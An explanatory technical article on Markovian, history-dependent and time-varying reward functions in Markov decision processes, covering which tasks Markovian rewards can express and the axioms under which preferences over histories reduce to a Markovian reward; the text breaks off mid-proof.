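# Reward functions that depend on history or change over time in Markov decision processes

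## What makes a reward function Markovian, history-dependent or time-varying?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In an ordinary MDP, a fixed rule determines the reward from the agent's current state and action alone. Many goals do not seem to fit this pattern at first. A courier should earn its fee at the door only if it picked up the parcel beforehand, and a taxi driver earns more at rush hour than at three in the morning. The reward depends on the past in the first case and on the time in the second, and some useful results about MDPs then fail or need to be modified.

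### The standard model

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t,a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the probability of the next state does not depend on anything earlier.

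*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on low charge) go and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can. If the robot searches on low charge, its battery may run flat, and the reward is then −3 because somebody has to rescue it.

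A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, can use the whole history $h_t = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$, and $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after that history. A stationary policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ depends only on the current state and does not change over time. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state. A robot that searches when its charge is high and recharges when it is low follows a stationary deterministic policy. If the robot also takes a break after every third search, its policy depends on history.

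The agent wants a large return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to a finite total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is one reason to discount. Discounting also favours speed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

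The value function of a policy is its expected return from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

That is, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what the agent will collect on average if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The return has a simple recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and the value of a stationary policy inherits it. The result is the Bellman equation:

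$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big)$$

The value of a state equals the reward the agent expects right away plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. With $n$ states this is a system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, and it has exactly one solution. For the best achievable value $V^{*}$ the average over actions becomes a maximum:

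$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big)$$

Every finite discounted MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this policy is optimal among all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones. An agent gains nothing from remembering the past because how it reached a state does not affect what it can still earn from there. This requires that, given the current state and action, neither the transitions nor the rewards depend on earlier history. The argument no longer holds when the rewards depend on that history, even if the transitions do not.

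### Rewards that depend on the past

A Markovian reward depends only on the current transition, by a fixed rule $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Including the next state is optional, since averaging over the possible next states gives a function of state and action with the same expected returns. A non-Markovian or history-dependent reward has the form $R(h_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, so two identical transitions can have different rewards if their histories differ.

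A small delivery problem shows the difference. An agent at a junction can go left to a coffee machine or right to an office. Each is one step away, and the only move from either place is back to the junction. The agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching the office if it has fetched coffee since its last visit there, and every other move earns 0.

Let the state be the agent's location, so that there are three states. The transitions are Markovian, with left leading to the machine and right leading to the office. The reward is not Markovian in this state. An agent that steps right from the junction makes the same transition whether or not it has been to the machine, but it earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. No function of state, action and next state can return both numbers for the same input.

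The reward becomes Markovian if the state records whether the agent is carrying coffee as well as its location. The environment and the rewards are unchanged, but stepping right from "junction, with coffee", which earns 1, and stepping right from "junction, without coffee", which earns 0, are now different transitions. The number of states grows only from three to four, because the agent always has coffee at the machine and never has any after arriving at the office.

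Removing information from the state can also make a Markovian reward history-dependent. If the can-collecting robot's state omits the battery level, the expected reward for another search depends on how much the robot has searched since it last recharged. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process. The state must include every aspect of the past that matters for the future. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is defined.

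Any history-dependent reward becomes Markovian if the state includes the whole history. Murphy notes that the Markov assumption loses no generality, since one can always expand the state in this way. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, model a conversational agent as an MDP whose state is the transcript of the conversation so far. But with the whole history as the state, no state ever occurs twice. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the agent learns nothing about one history from experience with another unless it has some way to generalise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

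Designers also cannot always choose the state. Murphy's example is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and receives goals in plain language, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. The agent sees only images, not the game's internal state, and even with access to that state it would be hard to tell from a single transition whether the sheep has been sheared. The MineDojo project therefore trained a reward model that compares the last $K$ video frames with the text of the goal. That reward is Markovian with respect to a window of $K$ frames but not with respect to a single frame. A fixed window does not help when the evidence that a task is complete lies further back.

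### Rewards that change over time

A time-varying reward is a rule $R_t(s,a,s')$ that changes between time steps. It matters a great deal whether the agent knows the change in advance and whether the agent causes it.

A reward function can change over time on a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal and colleagues treat tasks of fixed length $H$ whose definition includes a separate reward function $r_h$ for each step $h$. Adding the step number to the state makes such a reward Markovian, because a single fixed function then gives the reward $r_h(s,a)$ from the augmented state $(s,h)$ and the action $a$. However, a policy must then store an action for each state at each step, which multiplies its size by $H$. Agarwal and colleagues say that in practice people rarely use the step-by-step form, and instead add information about time to the state and rely on approximation to keep the policy compact.

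*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that never stop learning, describes a taxi driver who meets different patterns of traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. An experienced driver with a watch knows when the patterns will change. But a learner that adjusts its policy only to the current hour tends to forget what it learned about the other hours.

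Unpredictable change is a different problem. The review points out that time can be counted as part of the full state even when the agent cannot observe it. The rewards and transitions then look stationary again, and the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it sees only part of the state. But this reformulation does not help the agent predict future rewards. If rewards can change arbitrarily, past experience gives no consistent signal to learn from, so researchers usually assume some structure. One common assumption limits the speed of change, so that the reward for a given transition changes by less than $C\,|t-t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$, for some constant $C$. Another is that the reward can jump but stays fixed between jumps.

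Finally, the agent may bring about the change itself. In the vocabulary of *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), change that happens whatever the agent does is passive, and change that the agent may affect is active. A timetable and a bolt from the blue are both passive; they differ in what the agent knows. Active change is common wherever several agents learn side by side. Suppose the agent's reward $r(s,a,b)$ depends on its own action $a$ and on a rival's action $b$. If the rival picks $b$ with fixed probabilities $\mu(b\mid s)$, the agent can average the rival away and is left with an ordinary Markovian reward:

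$$r(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)$$

If the rival learns, $\mu$ changes and so does the average, even though the underlying payoffs stay the same. If the rival learns from the agent's actions, those actions partly cause the change.

How easily the agent can observe a change in reward also matters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt only through a record of their experience, without further training. It classifies the changes these agents face by what changes, how the change unfolds and how easily the agent can observe it. After a hidden switch in the reward function, the record is full of old rewards that mislead the agent, though they become useful again if the earlier function returns.

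The boundary between time-varying and history-dependent rewards is not sharp. A reward that follows a known schedule is formally a history-dependent reward that depends only on the number of steps so far. A reward that the agent changes through a fixed mechanism is history-dependent too. In the delivery problem, for example, one could say that a trip to the coffee machine changes the reward at the office from 0 to 1. The term "time-varying" is still useful because an agent that can alter its own reward function raises a question that the delivery problem does not, namely whether the agent should judge the alteration by the old function or the new one.

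### What the reward is for

Abel and colleagues distinguish two uses of reward in reinforcement learning, which are to define the task and to provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them can undermine both. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, since a program rewarded for captures might find a way to make them while losing the game. Similarly, a small bonus for each visit to the coffee machine may help the delivery agent discover that coffee matters, but a bonus greater than 1 makes it best to shuttle between the junction and the machine forever without delivering anything.

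There is a safe way to scatter crumbs. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add to each reward the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. As Murphy explains, the new return is the old return plus a constant. The constant depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so adding these terms doesn't change the task or how policies rank. The added terms do give the agent more frequent feedback and change how fast it learns.

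Using reward to define a task involves a large philosophical claim, the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004 and the textbook repeats. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the field's implicit assumptions, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. This matters in practice because, if some tasks have no Markovian reward in the states available to the designer, neither choosing the reward values more carefully nor training the agent for longer will convey those tasks.

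The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal means a particular deterministic policy $\pi^{*}$ that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that a reward of $+1$ for taking the action $\pi^{*}(s)$ and $-1$ for any other action then makes $\pi^{*}$ the best policy in any environment. But not every goal is a policy of that sort. A good delivery agent turns left at the junction on one visit and right on the next, and no deterministic policy over the three locations does that.

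A goal may also cover how behaviours other than the best one should rank. Abel and colleagues consider a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square. Whoever sets the task presumably cares about that difference, and a reward function that makes the right policy optimal can still rank the others in the wrong order.

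## Which tasks can no Markovian reward express?

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If a designer doubles every reward in an MDP, or adds the same constant to each, the ranking of policies stays the same. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is a preference among policies. The potential terms from the previous section change the rewards but preserve this preference.

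To express a task, a designer has to find rewards that rank policies as the task requires. Abel and colleagues define this for a fixed environment, which is an MDP without its reward function but with a discount factor and a start state. A reward function realises a task in that environment if the values of the policies from the start state meet all of the task's conditions. The definition also covers random starts, because one can add an extra state from which every action leads to a randomly chosen start state.

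### When the task is a single policy

A Markovian reward can always make a given deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving the policy's action in each state a higher reward than any other action. If the rewards are positive and episodes can end early, the agent might deviate from the policy to keep an episode going. A reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other is then safer, since no return can exceed 0.

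The same trick works for any deterministic behaviour if rewards can depend on history. The reward is 1 if the agent takes the action that the behaviour prescribes after the history $h$, and 0 otherwise. This construction can make the coffee-fetching agent of the previous section optimal, but it can also do so for a robot that only twitches.

This construction appears in a dispute about advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A highly capable agent would presumably avoid such mistakes and so look like it maximises expected utility. Many people think such agents are dangerous. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that every agent can be described as maximising expected utility.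 Let $U(h,a)=1$ if the agent's policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. Every agent maximises the $U$ defined from its own policy, including an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and has no goal in the ordinary sense.

Coherence arguments often rest on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Shah points out that without uncertainty the axioms require only transitive preferences, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Any agent meets this condition if it is choosing between whole histories. The theorem rules out more behaviour if utility depends on the state of the world at one moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would have that form. He expects an agent that maximises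 an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, though, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks that a system people can usefully model as a maximiser will also seem goal-directed. The twitching robot can't be usefully modelled this way, because writing down its utility function would require knowing its twitches in advance. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because they can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. Training may have the same effect, since a system graded on later outcomes scores badly if it runs in circles, even though some utility function over histories favours doing so. These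 replies concern which utility functions real systems are likely to have, and none disputes the construction. The existence of $U(h,a)$ doesn't help answer that question, because such a function exists for every system.

Reward designers ask too easy a question if they ask only whether some reward can make a behaviour optimal. The question becomes harder if the reward must be Markovian and the task involves more than one policy.

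### Sets and orderings

Abel and colleagues study three richer kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which splits the deterministic stationary policies into good and bad. They normally require every good policy to be optimal and every bad one to be worse, but they also consider a looser criterion that lets good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. The second is an ordering of policies, which may be partial. For example, a designer might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and have no view on the rest. The third is an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length $N$, which can convey a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty".

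Their main theorem is that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markovian reward can realise. Abel and Ho restate the result for sets of policies as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a designer can make any set of actions optimal by giving those actions a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0.

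### A different action in each state

The main counterexample has two states and two actions. A shopper walks back and forth between two shops forever and can buy milk or skip it at each visit. The state is the shop, and neither action affects where the shopper goes next. The task is to buy milk in one shop, no matter which, and never in the other.

Call buying $a_1$ and skipping $a_2$, and write $V(ij)$ for the value of the policy that takes $a_i$ in the first shop and $a_j$ in the second. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 (always buy) and 22 (never buy). Since the actions do not affect the shopper's movements, the discounted number of visits to each shop is the same under every policy. Call these numbers $n_0$ and $n_1$. Then

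$$V(ij) = n_0\,R(s_0,a_i) + n_1\,R(s_1,a_j)$$

and adding the values in pairs gives

$$V(12)+V(21) = V(11)+V(22)$$

Both sides contain the same four terms, so they are equal. If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is a contradiction. No Markovian reward can therefore express the task under either the strict or the loose criterion. Restating the task as an ordering over trajectories of length two does not make it expressible, because their returns $R(s_0,a_i)+\gamma R(s_1,a_j)$ satisfy the same identity.

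The example holds even if the shopper's route is not fixed, because in any MDP an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes elsewhere. So if buying and skipping are both optimal in each shop, all four combinations are optimal. Abel and colleagues conclude that the task remains inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

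A Markovian reward for buying in the second shop cannot depend on what happened in the first. Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the shopper already has milk, solves this problem. Suppose the first carton gives a reward of 1 and the second a reward of −1, with $\gamma=0.9$. Over a single round of the two shops, the discounted return is 1 for buying only in the first shop, 0.9 for buying only in the second, 0.1 for buying in both and 0 for buying in neither.

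Suppose instead that the shopper has to buy milk in at least one shop, so that 11, 12 and 21 are all acceptable. This task can meet the loose criterion but not the strict one. If the three acceptable policies have the same value, the identity gives 22 that value too, so the strict criterion fails. A reward of 1 for each purchase meets the loose criterion, because it ranks always buying first, buying in one shop second and never buying last. A designer who can accept unequal values among good policies can therefore express this task without changing the state.

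### Straight lines, coin flips and unvisited states

Abel and colleagues also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and a Markovian reward makes all four policies optimal, then every direction is an optimal move in every cell, so an agent that zigzags is also optimal.

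*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general rule behind this in an appendix. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markovian reward if and only if it can be defined by giving each state $s$ a non-empty list of allowed actions $o(s)$ and including every policy, deterministic or random, that uses only allowed actions. Given the lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly these policies optimal. Given a reward, the list for each state contains the actions with the highest optimal value there. The lists are separate for each state, so no Markovian reward can express a condition that links choices in different states.

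The rule also excludes tasks that require randomness. No Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

The grid example is weaker if the agent always starts from one known cell and always moves in the direction it chooses. Its position then shows which way it has been going, so a designer can penalise any departure from the four straight paths leading from the starting cell. A Markovian reward still cannot express a preference between policies that differ only in cells the agent never visits.

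Abel and colleagues give a two-state version of that problem. The only acceptable policy takes $a_2$ in the first state and $a_1$ in the second, but an agent that takes $a_2$ in the first state never reaches the second. Its choice in the second state cannot affect its value, so a policy that takes $a_2$ in both states ties with the acceptable one. This is an exception to the claim that a single policy is always expressible, because a reward can make the policy optimal but not better than one that behaves identically in practice. The exception seems harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

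### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

A designer with a particular task in mind needs to know whether that task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either produces a suitable reward function or correctly reports that there is none. It relies on the discounted number of times that a policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots$$

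Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. The environment and the policy fix these numbers, and the reward plays no part in them. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can solve a system of such inequalities efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies, the program maximises a margin $\epsilon$, subject to the constraints that all acceptable policies have equal value and that this value exceeds the values of the unacceptable policies by at least $\epsilon$. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a reward function that realises the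 task; if it is zero, no Markovian reward does.

The number of unacceptable policies can be a problem because there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, or 262,144 for nine states and four actions. The algorithm therefore looks only at the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 27 such neighbours.

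Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. Suppose every acceptable policy has a higher value than every fringe policy. A sequence of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can never reach an unacceptable one, because the first unacceptable policy it reached would be on the fringe and have a lower value. The optimal policy at the end is therefore acceptable. A sequence that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe to reach that optimum, so the starting policy's value is no higher than some fringe policy's, and therefore lower than every acceptable policy's.

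The same reasoning gives a test that needs no computation. A Markovian reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time without leaving the set. The milk task fails this test because changing "buy only in the first shop" to "buy only in the second" this way requires passing through a policy that buys in both shops or in neither, which is unacceptable.

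Similar programs handle orderings of policies and trajectories. All of them run in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the task's description, but a ranking of every deterministic policy is itself exponentially long. When the algorithm finds no reward, the cause may be the state rather than the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithm to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs.

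The efficiency depends on allowing any real numbers as rewards. If rewards can take only finitely many values, Abel and colleagues prove that the design problem is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. They show this for rewards of 0 or 1 by encoding a version of 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. The agent makes a single choice and then lands in a final state with a reward of 0 or 1. Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". One action leads to either state with equal probability, and the task requires this action to be better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1. Exactly one of the two states must then have reward 1, which sets the variable's truth value. For a clause such as "$x$ or $y$ or $z$", another action leads to the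 three "true" states with equal probability, and the task requires it to be better than a sure 0, which holds only if at least one of the three variables is true. Clauses of negated variables use the "false" states in the same way, so a reward function that satisfies every comparison also solves the logic problem. People who write rewards by hand often use only a few round numbers, which makes the general problem harder.

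A reward that works in one environment can fail in another. If several environments share the same states and actions, the designer can pool all the constraints in one linear program, which will find a common reward function if one exists. But there may be no common reward function even when the task is expressible in each environment separately. Abel and colleagues construct two environments in which the agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In the first, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. The task is to take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$, which means going to $s_1$ and staying there in the first environment, and doing the same with $s_2$ in the second. A reward that depends only on the state must favour $s_1$ in the first environment and $s_2$ in the second, so no single reward of this kind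 expresses the task in both.

Abel and colleagues infer that a designer must know exactly which environment the agent will face. Their example supports this only for rewards that depend only on the state. If the reward may also depend on the action, the designer can directly reward $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$, and the same reward function expresses the task in both environments. They suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't give an example.

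### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To find out whether counterexamples like the two-state ones are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks in small environments. Each data point used 200 random sets of acceptable policies. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They then varied one feature at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed.

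In nearly every setting, no Markovian reward could express some of the random tasks. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies in them became more different from one another. The one-state-at-a-time test explains the second trend, since policies that disagree in many states need a chain of acceptable policies to connect them, and a random set seldom contains one. The looser criterion, which lets good policies differ in value, made noticeably more tasks expressible.

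These results show that inexpressible tasks are easy to find by random sampling, but they do not measure how often a designer will meet one, because people do not pick acceptable policies at random. "Reach the goal by any safe route" allows many policies, each differing from the next in only a few places, and a Markovian reward handles this kind of set best. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

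A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function that the algorithm designed. It used the four-by-three grid from the previous section, which has a goal, a fire and one wall. The agent slips 35 per cent of the time and then moves at a right angle to the direction it chose. The usual reward function gives +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. The designed one made two very cautious policies optimal. When the agent is next to the fire, these policies never choose a direction in which a slip could land it there, and they rely on lucky slips to make progress.

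The agent used Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the return for each action in each state and updates its estimates as it goes, one step at a time. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. Performance was measured by how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of the two cautious ones. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward, but levelled off slightly short of a perfect match with the usual one.

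That gap doesn't make the usual reward worse. As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, the two reward functions encourage different policies, and the measure counts only similarity to the cautious pair. The designed reward also had an advantage because the algorithm built it from the policies the agent was supposed to find. The experiment does show that a reward function produced by a linear program can be easy to learn from, which the theory does not guarantee.

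### Several rewards at once

If a single Markovian reward cannot express a task, the designer might use several. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent a vector of $d$ Markovian rewards and sets a minimum value for each. A policy is acceptable if its value from the start state reaches every minimum, so the agent has to satisfy constraints rather than maximise a reward.

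Two rewards are enough for the milk task. Each purchase earns (0, 0) and each skip earns (1, −1), and the minimums are 2 and −8. In effect, the discounted number of skips must be at least 2 and at most 8. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a shopper who alternates between the shops, the values are:

| Policy | First value (minimum 2) | Second value (minimum −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in both shops | 0 | 0 | No |
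| Buy only in the first | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Buy only in the second | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Buy in neither | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura explains the general case geometrically by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$. For a single reward function with a minimum expected return, the policies that meet the minimum lie on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate good policies from bad ones only if the convex hull of the good points (the set of all their weighted averages) does not meet the convex hull of the bad points. In the milk task the hulls meet, because the midpoint between the two good policies is also the midpoint between the two bad ones. Miura relates such cases to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which these sets of policies violate.

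Several rewards give several boundaries, which can enclose the good points from different sides. A suitable vector of Markovian rewards exists if and only if no bad point lies in the convex hull of the good ones. For any set of deterministic policies, such a vector exists as long as no good policy has exactly the same counts as a bad one, because each deterministic policy is a corner of the space of possible counts and no corner is an average of other points. The rewards therefore cannot express a preference between policies that differ only in states the agent never visits.

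The result has practical limits. The proof allows one reward for each unacceptable policy, which could mean 79 rewards for a pair of acceptable policies in an environment with four states and three actions. Fewer are often enough, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding them or for checking the conditions.

A shopper who flips a coin at every visit to decide whether to buy also satisfies both constraints, because the discounted number of skips is 5 on average. Yet this shopper often buys in both shops or in neither. The random policy's counts are exactly the average of those of the two acceptable policies, so by Miura's condition, no number of additional Markovian rewards can exclude it. The vector therefore picks out the right policies only if the agent considers no random ones, but methods for constrained problems often do.

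Constraints are one of several ways to specify goals that go beyond a single Markovian reward. Abel and Ho compare eleven such "goal languages" by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. They count constrained, average-reward and risk-sensitive objectives, and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events), as more expressive than Markovian reward. All four still allow dynamic programming, which computes values step by step from the Bellman equation. Lexicographic goals, which put one objective strictly ahead of another, are also more expressive, but Abel and Ho list them as not allowing dynamic programming.

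## Which preferences over histories can be written as a Markovian reward?

In the previous section, a task was a set or ranking of policies in an environment that the designer knew. A designer can also state a goal without mentioning policies or a particular environment, by judging which courses of events are better than others. For example, a designer might prefer a delivery with coffee to one without, whatever the building. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney prove that a Markovian reward can represent preferences of this kind if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are classical conditions of rational choice, and the fifth limits how the past may affect preferences about the future.

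### Four axioms and a reward with perfect memory

At each step the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$. A transition $t$ is the pair $(o,a)$, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. The history $t\cdot h$ is $t$ followed by $h$, $h\cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. Because chance affects what happens, the designer has to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The notation $A\succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A\succ B$ that it is better, and $A\sim B$ that the two are equally good. The lottery $pA+(1-p)B$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

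These preferences also rank policies. In a given environment, each policy produces a lottery over histories of every length. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every length beyond some point.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms apply to all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

- Completeness: $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$, or both. The designer has a verdict on every pair.
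- Transitivity: if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A\succsim B$ if and only if $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$. An equal chance of $C$ on both sides makes no difference to the choice.
- Continuity: if $A\succsim B\succsim C$, there is a $p$ between 0 and 1 for which $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

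Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ that ranks lotteries by preference and gives each lottery the expected utility of its histories. If the best history has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of a history in between is the probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between that history and a gamble with chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a $p$ exists. Only the zero point and unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

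The four axioms already yield a reward. Set $u(\varepsilon)=0$ and pay the agent for each transition the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

The differences along any history add up to that history's utility. In the coffee problem, if utility counts the deliveries made with coffee, the formula recovers the original history-dependent reward. So every goal that satisfies the four axioms can be expressed as a reward, but that reward may depend on the entire history. An agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

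### The fifth axiom

A Markovian reward needs some regularity in how an early event affects the value of later ones. Bowling and colleagues require that placing a transition $t$ before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, so they rearrange the equation. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by $1+\gamma(t)$ makes each side the utility of a lottery. The result is the axiom of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, which must hold for every transition $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$:

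$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

If $\gamma(t)=1$, both sides are even gambles between the two futures, and the axiom means the designer doesn't care which one $t$ delays. Even if $A$ is far better than $B$, postponing $A$ by one step is no worse than postponing $B$. If $\gamma(t)=\tfrac12$, the odds are two to one, and a difference that comes after $t$ counts half as much as the same difference now. If $\gamma(t)=0$, then $t\cdot A\sim t\cdot B$ for all futures, so nothing after $t$ matters and $t$ in effect ends the episode.

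The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function $r(t)$ and a discount function $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),\qquad u(\varepsilon)=0$$

where $u$ represents the preferences and averages over lotteries as before. The reward function is unique apart from its unit of measurement.

The proof is short. The first four axioms supply $u$, which one can shift so that $u(\varepsilon)=0$. Define $r(t)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with $A=h$ and $B=\varepsilon$, take utilities on both sides and multiply by $1+\gamma(t)$:

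$$u(t\cdot h)+\gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

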